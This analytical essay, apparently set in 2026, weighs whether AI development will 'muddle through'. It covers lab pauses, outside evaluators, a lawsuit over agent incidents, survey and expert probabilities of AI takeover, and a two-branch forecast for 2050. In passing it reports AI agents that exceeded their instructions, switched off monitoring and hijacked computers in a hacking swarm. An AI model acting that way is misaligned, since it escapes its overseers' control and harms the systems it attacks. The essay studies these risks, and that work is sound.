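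Anthropic later behaved better than that policy required. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. That fits the February policy, which allows a pause when the company is ahead. The November delay fits less well, because by then GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capability index, as Zvi noted that month. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The six-week delay was nearly as long as the median model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index.

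But nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, notes that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough. The post also points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, before selling shares to the public, lists the delay among the risks to investors and warns that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. The blogger accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

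Anthropic's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition limits a developer's caution. The company has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Anthropic is presumably waiting less time than it thinks wise because its rivals aren't bound to wait too, though it also calls the 14 days a first experiment.

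The evidence that companies released models under commercial pressure is weaker, because it consists mostly of dates. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before, while it was seeking new funding, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the two companies as in a heated battle for business customers. Google released new Gemini models in the same weeks. Companies with a product nearly ready would probably have released it that autumn anyway. But the dates do show that OpenAI, after cancelling a release over safety, felt able to wait only about seven weeks before releasing the successor.

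Competition also spread some fixes. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and made the same promise. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

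In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how he thinks such copying works. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

Rivalry helped to produce the laboratories' promise to give evaluators access, but it also narrowed that access. According to Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the laboratories are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

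Not every company joined in. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. In November Meta's head of AI, Alexander Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that a government should force it to.

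### What governments could enforce

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. However, the European Union has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Illinois has passed a law that, once in effect, will require developers to undergo audits that companies had previously offered voluntarily.

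Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It still had some influence, since OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced the four evaluators.

The California lawsuit could bind OpenAI too, but only if the state wins or the company settles. Bonta wants a court to order better monitoring and more secure testing, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which OpenAI earns in under two minutes at its reported revenue. A court could count violations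 differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models would matter far more than the fine.

The state filed its suit four months after the hack. By then OpenAI had paused twice, restarted twice and cancelled a model, and it released a more capable one the day after the filing. Courts normally take years to decide such a case, and companies made almost all of the fixes in 2026 themselves.

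### Two readings of the year

On the favourable reading, 2026 went much as a defender of muddling through would have predicted. Agents failed in ways that alarmed people but did no great harm. Companies disclosed the failures, though late and incompletely, and reacted faster the second time. OpenAI caught one bad model before releasing it, and competitors began to copy each other's safeguards. Even Zvi, who thinks Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

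On the other reading, failures are growing faster than repairs. New incidents followed each restart, agents could switch off monitoring, and newer models were harder to monitor than older ones. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Hobbhahn's "catastrophe through chaos" scenario begins in a similar way.

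The number of incidents can't show whether fixes kept up with failures, because it also depends on how much people use agents and how hard they look for trouble. If agents fail half as often per task as they did a year ago, but companies give them ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many failures even though the agents are safer. The failure rate will have improved, but the people who investigate and repair failures will fall behind. Companies have published enough to show that both could be happening, but not the failure rates needed to tell whether they are.

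On the four conditions, the record shows that people survived the failures comfortably and corrected particular faults quickly. But they saw too little, often too late, and their understanding was poor, since new failures kept coming from places they had believed were safe. In 2026, people repaired the damage as fast as it occurred, but they did not keep up with its causes.

Avoiding a catastrophe in 2026 is weak evidence about the risk in later years. The same is true of having survived so far with nuclear weapons, and here the record is only one year long. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 1% and 10% equally likely would now be only about 52% confident that the risk is 1%.

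Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the systems of 2026 could have caused a catastrophe. If they were too weak to do so whatever their aims, a year without one was certain and is no evidence about stronger systems. The smaller failures are more informative, since they show how agents behave when a task gives them a reason to exceed their instructions and how long people take to notice. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That period begins in March 2027, so nothing that happened by December could confirm or refute his warning.

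## What probability each side can defend

Hardly anyone has published a probability for a middle outcome. Most published figures are for human extinction or an AI takeover. Subtracting one of these from 100% gives the chance of avoiding that disaster, which includes both muddling through and near-utopia. The best-known defenders of a middle outcome, Narayanan and Kapoor, give no figure. When they posted their 2025 essay on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, they said they had instead tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

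### The dispute over quantifying

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their doubts about such figures in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they still list among their foundational essays. They see only three ways to justify a probability of existential catastrophe. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has such a theory of technology and politics. That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement, supported by a record of good judgements.

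Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record would be little evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this floor changes only one forecast in a hundred, and even then it barely worsens the forecaster's score. With a floor of ε, an observer would need roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts to notice the difference under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, that is a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. Someone with a superb record could therefore put the risk of extinction at 1% when it was really one in a million, and nobody could tell from the record.

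They also point to how widely opinions vary. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) spend months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people for persuading others.

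This objection is strong against precise figures for small risks but weaker against a rough figure for the middle outcome. If something happens in 60% of cases, about 20 cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that 60% is a better forecast than 25%, but nobody has 20 comparable cases.

The lack of comparable cases is still a problem, including for Narayanan and Kapoor. Their own forecast relies heavily on comparisons with electricity and the internet. In the 2024 essay they denied that anyone could use the Industrial Revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. If they are right, the history of factories can't show that AI will stay normal either. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about present-day data in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low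 risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

In the comments on AI Snake Oil, a reader, Aryeh Englander, asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Part of their answer is that whoever wants to limit people's freedom has to justify it. That is a reasonable rule for legislation, but it doesn't help anyone decide which outcome is most likely.

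Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They also make a claim about probability when they call a middle outcome the median, but the claim is weak without a number because a median outcome can have a 10% chance or a 95% chance.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Hickman worked for Metaculus, which runs forecasting questions, and so had an interest in this conclusion. Accountability works best for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, such as those about benchmarks or economic effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of that kind. A probability for 2050 is useful mainly because its author has to state the premises behind it.

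### What the surveys asked

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group. For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers answered questions in October of that year. One question concerned the long-run effect on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided 100% among five answers:

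- extremely good, for example rapid growth in human flourishing;
- on balance good;
- more or less neutral;
- on balance bad;
- extremely bad, for example human extinction.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

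The total for the three answers in between is an unreliable estimate of the chance of muddling through. Part of "extremely good" belongs in the middle, because rapid growth in human flourishing is compatible with a middle outcome, as it was when the Industrial Revolution eventually brought it. Someone might also call a permanent but fairly comfortable dictatorship "on balance bad" when it is an existential catastrophe. The question also has no date, and it covers how good the future will be but not who will be in charge.

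AI Impacts ran its next survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed those invited by mistake. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 18.3%, and their median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

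This wording is close to the definition of an existential catastrophe, so the median answer leaves 90% for the middle and near-utopia together, and the mean leaves about 82%. Neither figure shows how to divide that probability between the two. The researchers also gave their answers before the events of 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that those answers ran from 0% to 100%. It also reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question. The models' 10% matches the human median, but this is weak confirmation because the models may be repeating what people have written.

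Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers now publish less. The wording of a question also affects the answers surprisingly strongly. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2098. These two events sound nearly the same, yet the 56 years between them cover most of the period in which a middle outcome might end.

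Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer but smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers in early October what effects they expected from AI. Good effects were expected by 48.5%, somewhat bad effects by 19.4% and extremely bad effects by 9.7%. The last figure is a share of researchers, not the probability they give to extremely bad effects. If all of them thought good effects had a 70% chance and extremely bad effects 30%, none would have chosen extremely bad effects.

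The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with its panel of AI experts. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. After titotal and others objected, the institute corrected the wording in *Introducing LEAP*. Even an actual probability of rapid progress would describe the technology in 2030, not whether people were still in charge of it.

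Other surveys use "catastrophe" for events that a middle outcome could easily include. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if people carried on as usual, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Covid exceeded both thresholds, and the world recovered. Experts in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Later generations might reverse that too. These forecasts are reasons to expect a middle outcome to be rough, but they are little evidence about whether it will last.

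The Metaculus question on Aaronson and Barak's five worlds comes closer to the forecast needed here, but its leading answer, Futurama at about 30%, covers only some of the middle outcomes.

### Estimates that depend on effort

Several researchers gave personal estimates in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade not unreasonable but added that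 "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

These figures can't be averaged because their periods and conditions differ. They also come from people who chose to speak up. Irving's came from a series of interviews in which safety staff are overrepresented, according to its producers, as reported in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The figures are evidence that well-informed people are frightened, but without a calculation behind each one, readers can't tell where two people disagree.

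Greenblatt (2025) gives more useful estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, because he ties them to five levels of effort and political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, the highest level. Under Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on the problem, with limited computing power. Under Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and he puts the risk at 75%.

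A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that risk estimates for AI lack a clear baseline. People can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth before considering how to deflect it, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling it as part of making a product. Greenblatt partly meets this objection by stating the level of effort each estimate assumes. Getting a single forecast from his figures still requires deciding how likely each plan is. If only Plans A and E were possible, moving ten percentage points of probability from E to A would lower the total risk by about seven points.

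His figures still can't be turned into a probability of muddling through. They cover only AI takeover, so the remaining 25% to 93% includes other catastrophes, such as a human dictatorship or an engineered pandemic, as well as near-utopia.

### Why Alexander's 56% is not a chance of muddling through

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential. AI might be partly misaligned or serve a regime with abhorrent values, or an engineered pandemic or nuclear war might strike on the way to superintelligence. The overall chance of this second kind of loss is therefore 24% (0.8 × 0.3), and the chance of avoiding both dangers is 56% (0.8 × 0.7).

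Much of this 56% is far better than a muddle. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, and in half of those cases it would look like utopia to us too. In the other half, people might be very happy but have given up important parts of human life, perhaps because a superintelligence keeps them entertained. If all 40% falls within the 56%, only 16% is left for futures that are neither ruined nor utopian. If the worlds that please only their inhabitants count as permanent losses, they fall outside the 56%, and the remainder rises to 36%.

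A more basic problem is that Alexander's calculation starts from the point of no return, so his 56% is the chance that things turn out all right after humans lose control. Strictly speaking, none of it is a middle outcome, because a world past that point fails the test for humans being in charge, however well AI systems treat them.

His dates are a better guide to the middle outcome than his estimates of the chance of disaster. His median date for AI that can do most knowledge work is 2034, and his median wait from then to the point of no return is ten years, with wide ranges around both. If we spread the probability evenly within each range and treat the two waits as independent, there is about a 40% chance that the point of no return comes by 2050. If instead a longer first wait always comes with a longer second one, the chance is about 53%. So on his numbers, people have roughly a 47%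 to 60% chance of still being able to stop AI in 2050.

The chance of a middle outcome in 2050 would be somewhat lower, since some of those worlds might already be near-utopian. Alexander's forecasts also set aside nuclear war. But the dates assume no international pause on AI research, and he gives a 40% chance that America and China will agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. This hardly changes his estimate of doom, because a pause mostly postpones the danger, but the delay is long enough to keep the world in the middle until 2050. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, can therefore give a middle outcome about even odds in 2050 while thinking it very unlikely to last.

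### Room between the extremes

Some people think forecasts like these leave too little space between ruin and utopia. In *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, Lovre traces the problem to a simplified story popular on LessWrong, in which one enormously powerful AI arrives and everybody either dies, if nobody has solved alignment, or lives in something like utopia, if somebody has. In that story, the probability is concentrated in two peaks, one near zero value and the other near the best possible future. Lovre expects the future to remain a compromise among many parties, and so puts more probability between the peaks.

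Lovre gives four reasons the world might muddle through. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems make the world more resilient before any system could take over. Its abilities may stay uneven, with systems that are superhuman at mathematics but not at much else. Trading with AI systems may be easier than many people suppose. And alignment may be fairly easy, while humanity shows little interest in using it for a hugely ambitious moral project.

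Solving alignment would not guarantee utopia, because people could still use perfectly obedient AI to pursue the same conflicting aims they have now. Governments, for example, would still quarrel over borders and taxes, even if AI gave them better advice.

The essay offers a rough sketch without numbers, and its middle doesn't quite match the middle outcome discussed here. A permanent settlement that achieved 30% of what humanity is capable of would fall between the two peaks, but it would be an existential catastrophe by definition because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. A decent compromise in which AI systems held most of the power would fail the test of human control. Lovre's reasons do justify giving the middle some chance of surviving very capable AI, while someone who believed only in the two peaks might put that chance at nearly zero.

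### A two-branch estimate for 2050

We can see how much each disagreement matters by fixing a date and splitting the future in two. In one branch, AI research starts to feed on itself and runs away before 2050. In the other, it doesn't. The chance of a middle outcome is then:

P = n · a + (1 − n) · b

Here n is the chance that runaway self-improvement doesn't happen by 2050, a is the chance that the middle holds if it doesn't happen, and b is the chance that the middle holds if it does. The table's inputs are all illustrative. A gradualist expects change to be slow enough for repair, and a critic expects self-improvement to cut the middle short.

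| | Gradualist | Critic | Critic with the gradualist's n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runaway self-improvement (n) | 60% | 25% | 60% |
| Middle holds without it (a) | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Middle holds in spite of it (b) | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle outcome in 2050 | 57% | 24% | 50% |

The gradualist's and the critic's estimates are 33 percentage points apart. If the critic adopted only the gradualist's view of self-improvement, the gap would shrink by 26 points. If the gradualist instead accepted the critic's 25% on that question, the gradualist's estimate would fall to a little under a third. Settling their differences over hospitals, regulators and safeguards would hardly change the result if they still disagreed about self-improvement.

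By the same formula, muddling through is more likely than not only if the chance of runaway self-improvement is below 50% with the gradualist's other inputs, or below 40% with the critic's. At the critic's estimate of 24%, muddling through can't be the most likely of the three outcomes, because catastrophe and near-utopia share the other 76% and at least one of them must have 38% or more.

These inputs suit a critic who is worried about speed. A critic who fears gradual disempowerment would instead dispute a, the chance that the middle holds without a runaway. If she accepted the gradualist's 60% but set a at 40%, the result would be 26%, almost the same as the first critic's. Evidence that self-improvement was slow would reassure the first critic but not the second. This matters when people pool forecasts, because critics who agree on the probability may share none of the premises behind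 it.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that when the inputs to an estimate like this are very uncertain, an average can hide what most of the possible worlds look like. Bates's best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, but Bates preferred to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The gradualist's 57% is likewise an average of two branches, one where the middle has an 85% chance and one where it has 15%. If people learn in the 2030s which branch they are in, the gradualist should move most of the way to that branch's figure, because a forecast near 57% would be wrong in either.

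A middle outcome that holds in 2050 may not last, because even a small yearly risk of leaving it adds up. The gradualist's 57% over the 24 years to 2050 corresponds to a steady risk of about 2.3% a year, and at that rate the chance of still being in the middle in 2100 would be only 18%. But the yearly risk may not stay constant. On the gradualist's inputs, self-improvement would not have run away in about nine in ten of the worlds still in the middle in 2050, and the yearly risk in those worlds would be only 0.7%. If it stayed at that level, the chance of a middle outcome in 2100 would be about 36%. That chance would be much lower if runaway self-improvement were merely delayed.

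### The range each side can defend

Each side can defend a range of probabilities, but not a single figure. The range below comes from shifting all three inputs together, as far as seems reasonable for someone who still holds the view.

| | Gradualist, low | Gradualist, high | Critic, low | Critic, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runaway self-improvement by 2050 | 50% | 75% | 15% | 40% |
| Middle holds without it | 80% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
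| Middle holds in spite of it | 10% | 25% | 2% | 10% |
| Middle outcome in 2050 | 45% | 74% | 12% | 40% |

Gradualists can defend a probability of roughly 45% to 75% for muddling through. They have to accept that scarce chips, slow experiments, the need for human judgement or a political decision will probably keep AI research from running away for another 24 years. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled makes it hard to put the chance of avoiding a runaway much above 75%. They also have to accept that the other ways muddling through could end, including war, engineered pandemics, gradual disempowerment and a peaceful arrival at near-utopia, have a combined probability of no more than about 20%. The record of 2026 offers some evidence that people can survive AI failures, but less that they can understand them. Gradualists near the bottom of the range can say that muddling through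 is the most likely of three outcomes, but not that it is more likely than not.

The critic can defend a probability of about 12% to 40% for muddling through. To do so, she must accept that runaway self-improvement is more likely than not by 2050, though nobody has yet shown that the speed-up at one company causes further speed-up. She must also accept that a runaway would nearly always end muddling through by that date, even if it began in the late 2040s and institutions resisted it. She doesn't have to be a pessimist, since the runaway could end in near-utopia. A critic who relies on gradual disempowerment can defend the same range, but she must accept that competition could take control away from people in less than 25 years.

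More confident claims require inputs that nobody can currently support. Suppose a gradualist raises the chance of a middle outcome to 95% without runaway self-improvement and leaves it at 15% with it. To put the overall chance of a middle outcome above 90%, he still has to believe that runaway self-improvement has at most about a 6% chance of happening. A critic who puts the chance of a middle outcome at 80% without a runaway and 2% with one has to be at least 96% sure that the runaway will happen to put the overall chance below 5%.
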